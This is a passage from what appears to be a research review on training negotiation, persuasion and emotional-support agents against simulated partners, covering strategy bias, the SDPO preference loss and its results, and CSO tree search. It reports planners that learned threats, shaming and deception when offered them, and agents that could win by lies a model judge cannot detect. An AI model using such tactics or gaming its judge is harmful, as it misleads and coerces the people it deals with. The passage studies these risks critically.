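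In the first realism test, researchers removed the last reply from real debates and had the simulated client write it. A judge then scored whether the client had been persuaded. These scores separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 when the client had a persona and 0.61 when it did not, where 0.5 is chance. When the judge read the people's own replies, the area was 0.96, so the client's replies left out most of the information about who changed their mind. In a second test, five people and simulated versions of them talked to the same persuader. Average scores were similar, but scores for paired conversations had a correlation of only 0.45 to 0.50. Such a client may be adequate for ranking persuaders, but it predicts poorly what would persuade a particular person. Some persuasion research infers the client's beliefs from the model's probabilities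 instead of its words.

### How the partner skews strategy

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, examined what simulated partners do to an agent's choice of tactics. They studied dialogue planners, which pick a strategy for each turn, such as making a counteroffer, and leave the wording to a language model. The four planners work differently:

- PPDPP starts with supervised training and then uses reinforcement learning on simulated conversations.
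- TRIP also uses reinforcement learning, and adds a model's guesses about what the user is thinking and will do next.
- GDP-Zero searches through possible continuations of the conversation with a prompted model.
- DPDP uses a quick learned policy for routine turns and a search for harder ones.

Each planner bargained over Craigslist items, comforted people in distress and asked for donations to charity. GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B supplied the simulations.

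The study measures narrowness in two ways. One is the preference-bias score, $B$, from *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The score treats strategies as competitors, and strategy $i$ beats strategy $j$ each time the planner picks $i$ where the reference answer is $j$. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of such wins, repeating the update below gives each strategy a preference $p_i$ under the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO also uses.

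$$
p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j/(p_i+p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i+p_j)}, \qquad
B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-1)^2}, \qquad
E = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i
$$

The preferences are scaled to average 1 across the $N$ strategies, so $B$ is their standard deviation. A planner with equal preferences scores 0. With four strategies and preferences of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, $B$ is 0.87. Strategy entropy, $E$, depends only on $q_i$, the share of choices that went to each strategy, and not on the reference answers. It is 0 if the planner always picks the same strategy and highest if it uses every strategy equally.

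These are the results with GPT-4.1, as $B$ / $E$. The baseline is a prompt that asks the model to choose a strategy.

| Task | Baseline | PPDPP | TRIP | GDP-Zero | DPDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 1.22 / 1.59 | 1.64 / 1.30 | 2.51 / 1.29 | 1.52 / 1.57 | 1.44 / 1.48 |
| Emotional support | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.61 / 1.28 | 1.80 / 1.20 | 1.20 / 0.61 | 1.32 / 1.04 |
| Persuasion | 1.02 / 2.08 | 2.92 / 0.26 | 1.51 / 1.39 | 1.20 / 1.91 | 1.20 / 1.94 |

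An entropy of 0.26 means PPDPP chose a single persuasion strategy more than nine times out of ten. PPDPP and TRIP had higher bias scores than the baseline on every task with every model family. The search-based planners were less consistent. In emotional support, GDP-Zero and DPDP had lower bias scores than the baseline with all three families, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that every planner amplifies bias.

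Using a narrow range of strategies isn't necessarily a fault, because one strategy may work best. It does seem harmful in emotional support, where Kang and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to responses from models less biased toward particular strategies. They also cut ChatGPT's bias score from 1.38 to 0.36 by letting a small fine-tuned model choose its strategies. Learning to plan therefore doesn't have to narrow an agent's range of strategies, and the simulated practice is a more likely cause.

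To find out which part of the simulation was responsible, Huang and colleagues varied the models used for the planner's side, the simulated user and the critic that assigns rewards. They tested three models in each role, which gave 27 combinations per planner on each task, or 324 experiments across four planners and three tasks. They used a convergence score to compare the resulting mixes of strategies. The score is 1 when two mixes are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

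Changing the simulated user had the largest effect. In negotiation, convergence was 0.2 to 0.4 when the user changed, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when only one of the other roles did. In emotional support, changing the user lowered it to between 0.1 and 0.3. The critic's influence is less clear, because the paper reports its lowest convergence for persuasion and then explains why critics should agree most there. Still, it is hard to dismiss the main finding that the same planner on the same task learned a different style for each simulated user. The experiment can't show which of those styles would work on people.

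The researchers then gave the simulated users varied personalities and ways of making decisions. They conclude that personas often make the bias worse, because each persona reacts predictably and the planner learns to exploit this. But in the note to their table, they report no statistically significant difference. The bias score did rise in all 36 comparisons, by 0.28 on average. That would be unlikely to happen by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they share models and tasks. The researchers also attribute the largest rise, 0.97, to PPDPP in the text, but in the table it belongs to GDP-Zero. The safest conclusion is that these personas didn't reduce the bias and may have increased it.

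### When threats are on the menu

In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues added unacceptable strategies to the planners' options. Negotiators could make threats and aggressive demands, supporters could minimise the person's problem or order them about, and persuaders could use shaming, coercion and deception. GPT-4.1 ran the simulation. Over ten rounds of training, two planners increasingly used these strategies, and their simulated success rose.

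In the published example, a buyer offers $380 for a sofa and loveseat, and the seller comes down to $550. The buyer calls the style bulky and dated, then warns that the seller may end up paying movers to clear the space. The seller drops to $520 and then $500. After several more exchanges, the buyer offers "$420 right now or no deal", and the seller accepts. The seller lowers the price in every reply after the first offer, regardless of the buyer's latest tactic.

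The paper labels the movers remark and the final ultimatum as threats, though both are fairly ordinary hard bargaining. It labels the buyer's statement that similar sets recently sold for about $430 as acceptable information, though the seller had no way to check it. If the buyer made that up, it was a more serious offence than either of the supposed threats.

The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's conclusions about real-world harm. No people took part, and the researchers supplied the unacceptable strategies and wrote prompts that got around the model's safety training, so the planners only had to select a strategy. An agent that writes its own replies would first have to come up with a threat. Agents can develop deceptive tactics without help, though, as the negotiators trained by Lewis and colleagues did when they learned to feign interest in worthless items.

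The planners also used reinforcement learning or search instead of DPO. DPO would also favor threats, since a threat that makes the partner give in produces a winning dialogue. But DPO usually learns from a fixed set of conversations, so a tactic that is rare in that set is less likely to become steadily more common over ten rounds.

### Checks before training

Trainers can test a simulated partner before training against it, starting with whether it ever refuses. One easy test is to pair it with a deliberately bad agent that ignores questions and keeps asking after a clear no. If the partner still agrees, training against it will reward almost any behavior.

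Real customers resist more often than simulated ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. One model wrote the customer's next reply at several points in a sample of these conversations, based on the exchange so far, and another model classified the real and simulated replies. Customers who never bought resisted in 25.1% of their real replies and 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers were considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Training against such a partner would teach an agent to pitch too much.

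Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient removed most of the average error. Chen still considers the problem unsolved, because the simulator continued to make customers who didn't end up buying too keen, and now made those who did too reluctant. That seems too harsh. The simulator has only the conversation so far, which doesn't reveal who will go on to buy, so even a perfect one would err in these two directions. The instruction looks like an easy improvement, at least for the average customer.

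The next check is whether the partner punishes lies it could detect. Trainers can give it a fact, such as the item's true age, and compare how it treats an agent that contradicts the fact with how it treats an honest one. The customer that Wang and colleagues used to test IB-RL punishes lies only mildly. A false "lowest price" or invented urgency lowers its trust by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but leaves its willingness and patience unchanged. Asking again after an explicit refusal lowers all three. This check can't cover lies about things the partner has no information on, such as a rival buyer, because no partner could detect them.

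The last check is whether the partner behaves like people in recorded conversations. Simulated users differ from real ones even in simple ways. In tests of AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* finds polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded with up to 77.8% of simulated customers but 63.6% of real people.

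Training against a simulated user that imitates people more closely can produce a better agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used online reinforcement learning to train the same small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. Training against a model prompted to act as a user made no clear difference, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the simulated user had been fine-tuned on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, personas helped but didn't close the gap between prompted and fine-tuned simulators, and neither did a larger prompted model. These users wanted help with their writing, so the gain may not carry over to an agent trying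 to sell them something.

Suh and colleagues also describe a cheaper test: pairing each trained agent with partners it has never met. The assistant trained with the prompted user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two users. A short trial with two or three candidate partners could reveal the same weakness with unfamiliar partners before trainers pay for thousands of conversations.

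## Building preference pairs and training a social agent

A preference pair can contrast two single replies, two segments of several turns, or two whole conversations. Ma and colleagues tested all three on the same social tasks when they developed segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO). Their procedure uses GPT-4o to make most of the decisions about each pair.

### How SDPO makes a pair

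The agent starts as a clone of GPT-4-turbo, and the conversations in which it scores below 7 for its goal supply the losing examples.

Suppose the clone plays the buyer in SOTOPIA's phone sale, with a target price of $454. The seller asks for $620, and the buyer says this sounds fair but asks for a small discount. They settle on $600 and arrange to meet. The researchers would turn this dialogue into a preference pair in three steps.

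1. GPT-4o looks for the faulty turn, meaning a reply that mattered for the goal and could have done more for the goal or the relationship. Here that is probably the request for a little off.
2. The agent replays the conversation from that point five times, and the best replay becomes the candidate winner. If it beats the original on neither goal nor relationship, the researchers drop the conversation.
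3. GPT-4o marks the part of the winning replay that made it better, beginning with the replayed turn. The researchers take a part of the same length from the original. The pair might then contain the buyer's new, lower offer and the reply after it, but not the arrangements for meeting.

Judging by the researchers' counts, GPT-4o found a faulty turn in about 1,200 conversations, and 1,019 of these produced a pair. So in roughly 85% of its failures, the agent could do better with five more attempts and no further training. Some of the low scores were probably due to chance. GPT-4o apparently placed the fault in the agent's first or second reply in 78% of cases, so most replays covered nearly the whole conversation.

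Of the 1,019 pairs, 89% have segments of length 3. This length seems to include the partner's turns, because every segment starts and ends with the agent and nearly all the lengths listed are odd. If so, a typical segment has two agent replies with one partner reply between them. Only the agent's replies count in the loss.

Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's work on 40 pairs. On average, they judged its choice of faulty turn correct in 27 pairs, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2. The figures for its choice of segment were 25, 13 and 2. They mostly found the ambiguous choices reasonable but couldn't tell whether they were the best. GPT-4o seems to make few gross errors, though the sample is small and the checkers had designed the method.

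### The session-level losses and SDPO

Two earlier methods compare whole attempts at a task. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO for agents that shop on a simulated website, run simulated science experiments and do household tasks in a text-based world. After learning to imitate an expert, the agent tried each training task again. If it did worse than the expert, the two attempts became a preference pair. ETO raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar science tasks. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used the same three kinds of task and introduced DMPO, which gives more weight to early steps.

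Ma and colleagues adapted both methods to social dialogue. They kept the losing conversations from SDPO, but the agent produced the winners by starting each conversation again from the beginning, five times. The three losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ETO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\log\rho_t^w-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\log\rho_t^l\Big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\rho_t^w-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\rho_t^l\Big)\\
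\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\big(\log\rho_t^w-\log\rho_t^l\big)\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

- $\rho_t^w$ is the probability that the policy gives to the agent's reply at turn $t$ of the better conversation, divided by the probability under the reference model. $\rho_t^l$ is the same ratio for the worse conversation.
- $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of replies by the agent in the two conversations.
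- $e$ is the faulty turn, and $k$ is the number of the agent's replies in each segment.
- $\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$ is DMPO's weight for each reply, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and three replies, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

All three add up the changes in probability across several replies and then apply the ordinary DPO formula to the totals. ETO and SDPO differ only in which replies they include.

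With $\beta = 0.1$ and three replies on each side of a pair, the log-ratios partway through training might be 2, 1 and 0.5 for the better segment and −1, −0.5 and 0 for the worse one. The totals are then 3.5 and −1.5, so the bracket is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the SDPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. DPO on the first reply alone gives $-\log\sigma(0.3) = 0.554$, and DMPO with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 0.525.

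Which replies each loss trains matters more than the size of the loss. In this example, DPO on the first reply pushes that reply slightly harder than SDPO does (0.043 against 0.038 per unit of log-ratio), but it does not push the second and third replies, whereas SDPO pushes all three equally.

### Why the segments have equal length

SDPO takes its theory from DMPO. Ordinary DPO penalises the policy for changing the probability of a reply in a given context. DMPO and SDPO instead penalise it for changing how often the agent reaches a given point in a conversation and gives a given reply there. This frequency is the occupancy measure, $d$. For the best policy under that penalty, the reward for giving reply $y$ after history $h$ is

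$$
r(h,y) = \beta\log\frac{d_{\pi}(h,y)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h,y)} + \beta\log Z
$$

In DPO, the normalising constant $Z$ depends on the context, so it cancels only between replies to the same context. Here $Z$ is the same everywhere, so summing the rewards over $T$ replies gives $T$ identical copies of $\beta\log Z$, which cancel if both sides of the pair have the same number of replies. If the better side has two more replies, two copies of unknown value remain. If $\log Z$ were 2, they would add 0.4 to the bracket, which was only 0.5 in the example above.

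Whole conversations rarely have the same number of turns, but trainers can cut segments of equal length from them. DMPO handles unequal lengths by averaging the rewards instead of adding them. Ma and colleagues fairly object that Shi and colleagues, who introduced DMPO, never justify the averaging.

However, Ma and colleagues' own derivation seems to have a gap. An agent can reach its third reply only by giving the first two, so the occupancy ratio at the third reply contains the ratios of all three. Adding up the occupancy ratios for three replies therefore gives

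$$
\sum_{t=1}^{3}\log\frac{d_\pi(h_t,y_t)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h_t,y_t)} = 3\log\rho_1 + 2\log\rho_2 + \log\rho_3
$$

apart from earlier turns, which both sides share. The published loss counts each reply once. Counting them as the derivation seems to require would raise the total in the example from 5 to 12.5 and lower the loss to 0.252. DMPO keeps the uneven pattern, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 its weights approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Ma and colleagues argue that DMPO applies the discount $\gamma$ twice, but removing one discount would still leave the early replies with more weight.

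Equal weights are better justified for agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained such agents in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They work backwards from the end of an attempt to find the best policy at each step. This leads to the same sum of log-ratios as in ETO, with equal weights, and the two attempts don't need to have equal length. But this result holds only if the agent's output fully determines the other side's response, which is true when a computer runs a program but usually not when a seller answers an offer.

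If the other speaker's response is uncertain, the loss rewards luck as well as skill. Suppose a seller is equally likely to accept or refuse an offer of $450, and the buyer's expected goal score is 9 if the seller accepts and 5 if the seller refuses. The average is 7, so a replay in which the seller accepts includes 2 points of luck, which the loss attributes to the buyer's words. Choosing the best of five replays makes lucky responses more common among the winners. Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is biased when a person or another language model supplies the responses. They suggest training a separate model to estimate how well a conversation is going, so that trainers can subtract the luck. Wang and colleagues, who developed SocialRL, list SVPO in their comparison of methods as one that combines preference pairs with such a model.

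Shi and colleagues concede that no loss can exactly optimise the objective in changing multi-turn environments in general, and they present DMPO as a good approximation. SDPO also seems best understood as an approximation, even though Ma and colleagues call their derivation rigorous. The exact weights may not matter much. ETO and DMPO trained on the same pairs, one with equal weights and the other favoring early replies, and their goal scores on the full test differ by at most 0.03. (Ma and colleagues print DMPO's weights without the factor $\gamma^t$, so the version they tested may not have been quite the original.)

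### Results on SOTOPIA

The table gives goal and relationship scores on SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios. In self-chat, each model talks to a copy of itself. GPT-4o judged every conversation.

| Agent | Self-chat | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 7.24 / 1.94 | 7.70 / 2.49 | 7.19 / 2.13 |
| Cloned | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 | 7.18 / 2.59 |
| Cloned, then copied the winners | 7.76 / 3.05 | 7.65 / 2.88 | 7.18 / 2.52 |
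| DPO on one reply | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 | 7.32 / 2.70 |
| ETO | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 | 7.38 / 2.56 |
| DMPO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 | 7.41 / 2.54 |
| SDPO | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 | 7.53 / 2.71 |
| GPT-4-turbo, for reference | 8.18 / 2.96 | 7.92 / 2.79 | 7.53 / 2.54 |

SDPO has the highest scores in every column, though GPT-4-turbo ties its goal score when the conversation partner is GPT-4o-mini. The third row shows that the losing examples matter, since training on SDPO's winning conversations alone barely improved on the clone. Results were similar with a second base model, Mistral, where goal scores in self-chat were 8.48 for SDPO, 8.34 for DMPO, 8.30 for ETO and 8.13 for DPO.

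SDPO's gain over the behavioral cloning baseline shrinks as the partner becomes less familiar, from 0.75 in self-chat to 0.60 with GPT-4o and 0.35 with GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the training. Self-chat also inflates the scores of any method that makes agents easier to deal with, because both sides have had the same training.

Every preference method made the agent's conversations longer than the clone's. Ma and colleagues argue that good social strategies need more words. SDPO still beat the other multi-turn methods when they ended its conversations after its tenth turn, so length alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

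On the hard subset, the advantage is less consistent.

| Agent | Self-chat | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 4.94 / 0.33 | 6.17 / 1.65 | 5.03 / 1.26 |
| Cloned | 6.51 / 2.60 | 5.71 / 2.13 | 4.43 / 1.76 |
| DPO on one reply | 6.69 / 3.00 | 6.37 / 2.43 | 5.18 / 1.68 |
| ETO | 6.40 / 2.80 | 6.47 / 2.50 | 5.20 / 1.81 |
| DMPO | 6.67 / 2.85 | 5.90 / 2.47 | 4.92 / 1.86 |
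| SDPO | 7.10 / 3.22 | 6.69 / 2.78 | 5.20 / 1.64 |

With GPT-4o-mini as its partner, SDPO ties ETO on goals but scores lower on relationship than both ETO and the cloned model. The whole procedure raises the goal score with this partner by only 0.17 over the untrained model, because much of the gain from preference training offset the loss from cloning.

These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers ran each test once and the hard subset has few scenarios. Comparing ETO with DMPO again suggests how large the noise might be. They almost tie on the full test, but on the hard tasks ETO is 0.57 ahead of DMPO with GPT-4o and 0.27 behind in self-chat. SDPO's 0.22 lead over ETO with GPT-4o could easily be noise too.

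### Which parts of the procedure matter

Ma and colleagues varied the length of the segments and left the rest of the procedure alone. The lengths include the partner's turns.

| Losing segment | Winning segment | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Matched to winner | Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
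| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| All turns from the fault on | All turns from the fault on | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Most of the improvement comes from going from one reply to two, and a third adds nothing. Letting GPT-4o choose the length helps in self-chat, but with GPT-4o as the partner, the gain over a fixed length of 3 is 0.03, which is too small to count as evidence from a single test. A large gain would be surprising, because GPT-4o chose a length of 3 for 89% of the pairs.

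The last row shows the effect of branching conversations at the faulty turn, as SDPO does, without trimming their endings. The resulting agent did no better than one trained with ETO on conversations that started from scratch (8.19 against 8.29 in self-chat). Branching at the fault doesn't seem to help by itself, perhaps because the fault usually comes so early. The benefit seems to come from trimming the conversations and matching their lengths.

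When the losing segment was longer than the winning one, training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a normal conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results with unequal lengths to the $\log Z$ terms that don't cancel. That may be part of the reason, but a longer winning segment also leaves such terms, and those runs did not collapse. A simpler explanation is that when the losing segment is longer, training pushes down the probability of more replies than it pushes up. DPO can already lower the probability of good and bad replies together, and the imbalance would make this worse.

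The researchers also varied the agent's conversation partner in the training data. When tested in self-chat, an agent trained only on pairs from self-chat scored 8.42, one trained only on pairs from conversations with GPT-4o scored 8.09, and one trained on both scored 8.56. Ma and colleagues conclude that a mixture of partners makes the agent more socially intelligent, but the mixture also has more pairs than either source alone, so the extra data could explain some of the gain. Oddly, when tested with GPT-4o, the agent trained only on self-chat also did slightly better than the one trained on GPT-4o conversations, 7.96 to 7.88.

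Higher-scoring winning conversations didn't always train a better agent. When GPT-4-turbo produced the winners for the self-chat pairs, they scored higher than the agent's own, but the trained agent's self-chat goal score fell from 8.42 to 8.11. The agent gave GPT-4-turbo's replies a much lower probability than the losing replies, and Ma and colleagues suspect this gap hurt training because the agent had to learn from replies it would hardly ever have given. Similarly, starting conversations from scratch produced higher-scoring winners than replaying them from the faulty turn, but the resulting agents were weaker.

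This seems to conflict with the original ETO, which worked well with expert attempts as winners. But Song and colleagues' agent had already learned to imitate those attempts, so they were probably much closer to what it would have produced itself. The practical lesson for social dialogue is to let the agent produce both the winner and the loser in each pair, even if a stronger model could write a better winner.

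### Retests and new methods in 2026

Two groups have since trained SDPO agents to compare with their own methods. SDPO did worse than cloning in the SocialRL comparison, but the second comparison was more favorable to SDPO. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a newer and smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The trained agent's partner was the untrained version of the same model, and DeepSeek-v4-pro was the judge, so GPT-4o played neither role. The table gives scores on all 450 tasks and on the 70 hard ones. The maximum score for social rules is 0, and tokens are the short pieces of text that language models produce.

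| Agent | Goal, all / hard | Relationship, all / hard | Social rules, all / hard | Tokens, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 / 3.46 | −0.19 / −0.83 | −0.67 / −1.06 | 300 |
| Cloned from a larger model | 4.84 / 3.76 | 0.48 / −0.60 | −0.25 / −0.70 | 293 |
| Cloning, then SDPO | 5.28 / 3.54 | 1.49 / 0.34 | −0.12 / −0.23 | 436 |
| TACT | 5.61 / 4.37 | 0.82 / −0.49 | −0.23 / −0.57 | 281 |

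Over all tasks, SDPO raised the goal score by almost a point. On the hard tasks, its goal score was only 0.09 above the untrained model's, while its relationship score rose by more than a point. SDPO seems to have made the agent more pleasant but not much more effective when the two characters' goals conflicted most. The trained agent also used 45% more tokens than the untrained model, which fits the longer conversations that Ma and colleagues saw.

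TACT, a method from Gong and colleagues, also compares continuations from the same point, but it doesn't use preference pairs. For each reply the agent gives, a larger model suggests two alternatives. One says the same thing more briefly, and the other may change the strategy. The partner answers the original and each alternative once. TACT then measures how much each exchange raises the probability that the agent's own model assigns to the text of its goal, and picks the alternative with the largest gain per token. In the last step, a form of distillation, the larger model reads the chosen alternative and assigns a probability to each token of the agent's original reply, and training moves the agent towards those probabilities.

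The measure for choosing alternatives is a weak predictor of the final goal score. Gong and colleagues played out 351 comparisons to the end and found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between an alternative's advantage on the measure and its advantage in the final goal score. Alternatives that beat the agent's reply on the measure did lead to slightly higher goal scores, by 0.15 on average. An agent trained on randomly chosen alternatives still scored 5.05 over all tasks, well above the untrained model's 4.33, so much of TACT's gain may come from having a larger model as a teacher. The researchers also evaluated many TACT checkpoints during development and report one from before the end of training, which probably makes TACT look better than it is.

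A third project keeps the preference pairs but goes back to single replies. *From Utterance to Vividity* (2026) introduces ALPO, a method for translating film subtitles, and applies it to social agents in an appendix. GPT-4o finds the faulty turn by SDPO's criteria, and the agent then produces five candidate replies at each turn from there on. Two replies to the same history satisfy the original DPO derivation exactly, so unequal lengths are no longer a problem. But the best of the five has to be chosen before it is known where each would lead, a guess that SDPO avoids by replaying more of the conversation.

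### Do better relationships rule out deception?

Because goal and relationship scores rose together, Ma and colleagues infer that their agents weren't winning through threats or deception. But some lies raise both scores. A seller who falsely says "I've had a higher offer, but I'd rather sell it to you" may get a better price and make the buyer like them more.

The inference is weakened further because GPT-4o serves as both partner and judge. If GPT-4o tends to accept a certain kind of false claim as true, a reply containing that claim can persuade it as the partner and get a high score from it as the judge. The reply then becomes the preferred one in a pair, and the final test is unlikely to penalize it. Model judges also tend to overrate agents trained this way, so rising scores are weaker evidence of good conduct than they seem.

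Unlike a partner, SOTOPIA's judge can read both characters' backgrounds and private goals, so it could notice when a seller misstates something in the scenario, such as the condition of the phone. Like a partner, though, it usually cannot check an invented offer.

The scores for social rules are more direct evidence, since the judge is instructed to assess whether the agent broke moral rules or laws. Ma and colleagues report only goal and relationship scores, but Gong and colleagues' retest covers all seven dimensions. SDPO had the best social-rules score of the eight agents they compared, both overall and on the hard tasks, according to a judge that wasn't used to build SDPO's procedure. This makes it less likely that SDPO teaches agents to threaten or insult people. But agents could still learn lies that a reader of the transcript couldn't detect, and an average score can hide a few serious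 violations. Gong and colleagues also warn that pursuing a private goal efficiently can involve coercion or unreliable promises that their own training signal wouldn't detect.

A more convincing test would give agents tasks in which lying would help them reach their goals and the true facts are recorded, then count false statements before and after preference training. If goal scores rose while the number of false statements stayed the same, Ma and colleagues' inference would be much stronger.

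## Training for emotional support

The goal of emotional support is the other person's wellbeing, unlike in negotiation, where their interests may conflict with the agent's. Most trainers score this by how caring the agent's replies look or how the person seems to feel by the end of the conversation.

### The ESConv conversations

Much of this research builds on ESConv, a dataset that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. In each conversation, a help-seeker brings a problem, such as a breakup or a lost job, and rates their distress from 1 to 5. A supporter, who can't see the rating, tries to lower it. Supporters usually explore the problem first, then offer comfort and finally discuss what to do. They choose one of eight strategies before writing each message.

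| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem | 20.9% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points out strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes something to try | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names what the person seems to feel | 7.8% |
| Information | Offers facts or resources | 6.1% |
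| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the problem more concisely | 5.9% |
| Others | Exchanges greetings, thanks and so on | 18.1% |

The timing of a strategy matters. Suggesting a walk may offend someone who hasn't yet explained what is wrong.

The supporters were crowdworkers, and 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training. In the 1,053 conversations that the researchers kept, average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14. That drop overstates how well the supporters did, because the researchers chose conversations partly by whether distress had fallen. The supporters also weren't professionals, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that professional counselling norms discourage self-disclosure, which is common between peers.

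### Chain-of-Strategy Optimization

Supervised training on these dialogues gives the model one correct reply per turn and no examples of poor choices. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, used a tree search to supply the poor choices. They started with 100 dialogues from ExTES, a dataset written by a language model, and merged its strategies into eight that differ somewhat from ESConv's. GPT-4o-mini played four roles:

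- The seeker describes a problem and answers the supporter.
- The strategy ranker rates how well each strategy would suit the next turn.
- The supporter writes a reply that uses a given strategy.
- The scorer rates replies from 0 to 4 on empathy, information (the quality of the advice), human-likeness and strategy.

Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations of a conversation and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. Each node in the tree consists of a supporter's reply, the strategy it uses, and the seeker's answer. The search repeats four steps.

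1. **Selection.** Starting from the first message, the search moves down the tree and picks the node $S$ with the highest value of $Q(S) + c\,P(S)\sqrt{N(\text{parent})}/(N(S)+1)$ at each level. $Q$ is the node's average reward so far, $P$ is the ranker's rating converted to a probability, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is 1. The second term favors strategies that the ranker likes but the search has rarely tried.
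2. **Expansion.** The supporter writes a reply using the selected strategy, and the seeker answers.
3. **Simulation.** The conversation continues for a few turns with the top-rated strategy each time, and the scorer rates the supporter's replies.
4. **Backpropagation.** The average reward updates $Q$ for every node on the path.

The reward combines the scores for empathy, information, human-likeness and strategy:

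$$
R = \frac{E + I + H + 7S}{10} - 3
$$

The maximum is 1. After the search, trainers keep the complete conversations in which every node has a $Q$ above 0.5. They pair each reply in these conversations with alternatives from the same point that have a $Q$ below 0.5, then train on the pairs with turn-level DPO. Although each pair compares single replies, $Q$ also reflects how the next few turns went.

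Strategy makes up 70% of the reward. A reply that scores 4 for strategy and 3 for everything else earns 0.7 and is a winner, while one that scores 3 for strategy and 4 for everything else earns 0.3 and is a loser. Three people compared 100 of the pairs and preferred the winner's strategy in 61% of judgments and the loser's in 15%. The figures for empathy were much closer, at 46% and 33%.

The search turned the 100 dialogues into 423, with 3,113 preferred replies and 8,157 rejected ones. The table shows how well the trained models chose strategies. The first number is macro F1, which measures agreement with the reference strategies (maximum 100), and the second is the preference-bias score, where lower is better. For the last column, the researchers replaced the low-scoring alternatives with replies that used randomly chosen strategies.

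| Model | Untrained | Supervised | CSO | CSO, random losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 / 1.18 | 31.3 / 2.65 | 34.5 / 1.11 | 31.8 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 / 2.47 | 21.5 / 2.45 | 23.2 / 2.09 | 22.9 / 2.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.3 / 1.33 | 31.4 / 1.55 | 35.8 / 1.23 | 29.9 / 1.22 |

CSO beat supervised training on both measures with all three models. Searching for good losing examples clearly helped Llama and Gemma, but random ones worked almost as well for Qwen. These runs trained a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead, CSO had a higher bias score than supervised training, 1.54 to 1.29.

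On 100 samples, crowdworkers also preferred CSO to supervised training, by 68% to 20% on acceptability, 58% to 16% on effectiveness and 61% to 22% on sensitivity. A fourth measure, which the paper describes as the seeker's overall satisfaction, is the average of these three.

Some of the improvement may come from style. Preferred replies are about a quarter longer than rejected ones, probably because they include original ExTES replies, while the simulated supporter had instructions to be brief. So the model could learn to write like ExTES, which also supplied test data. Style can't explain the whole gain, since the randomly chosen rejected replies probably differed in length too.

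### DecoupledESC

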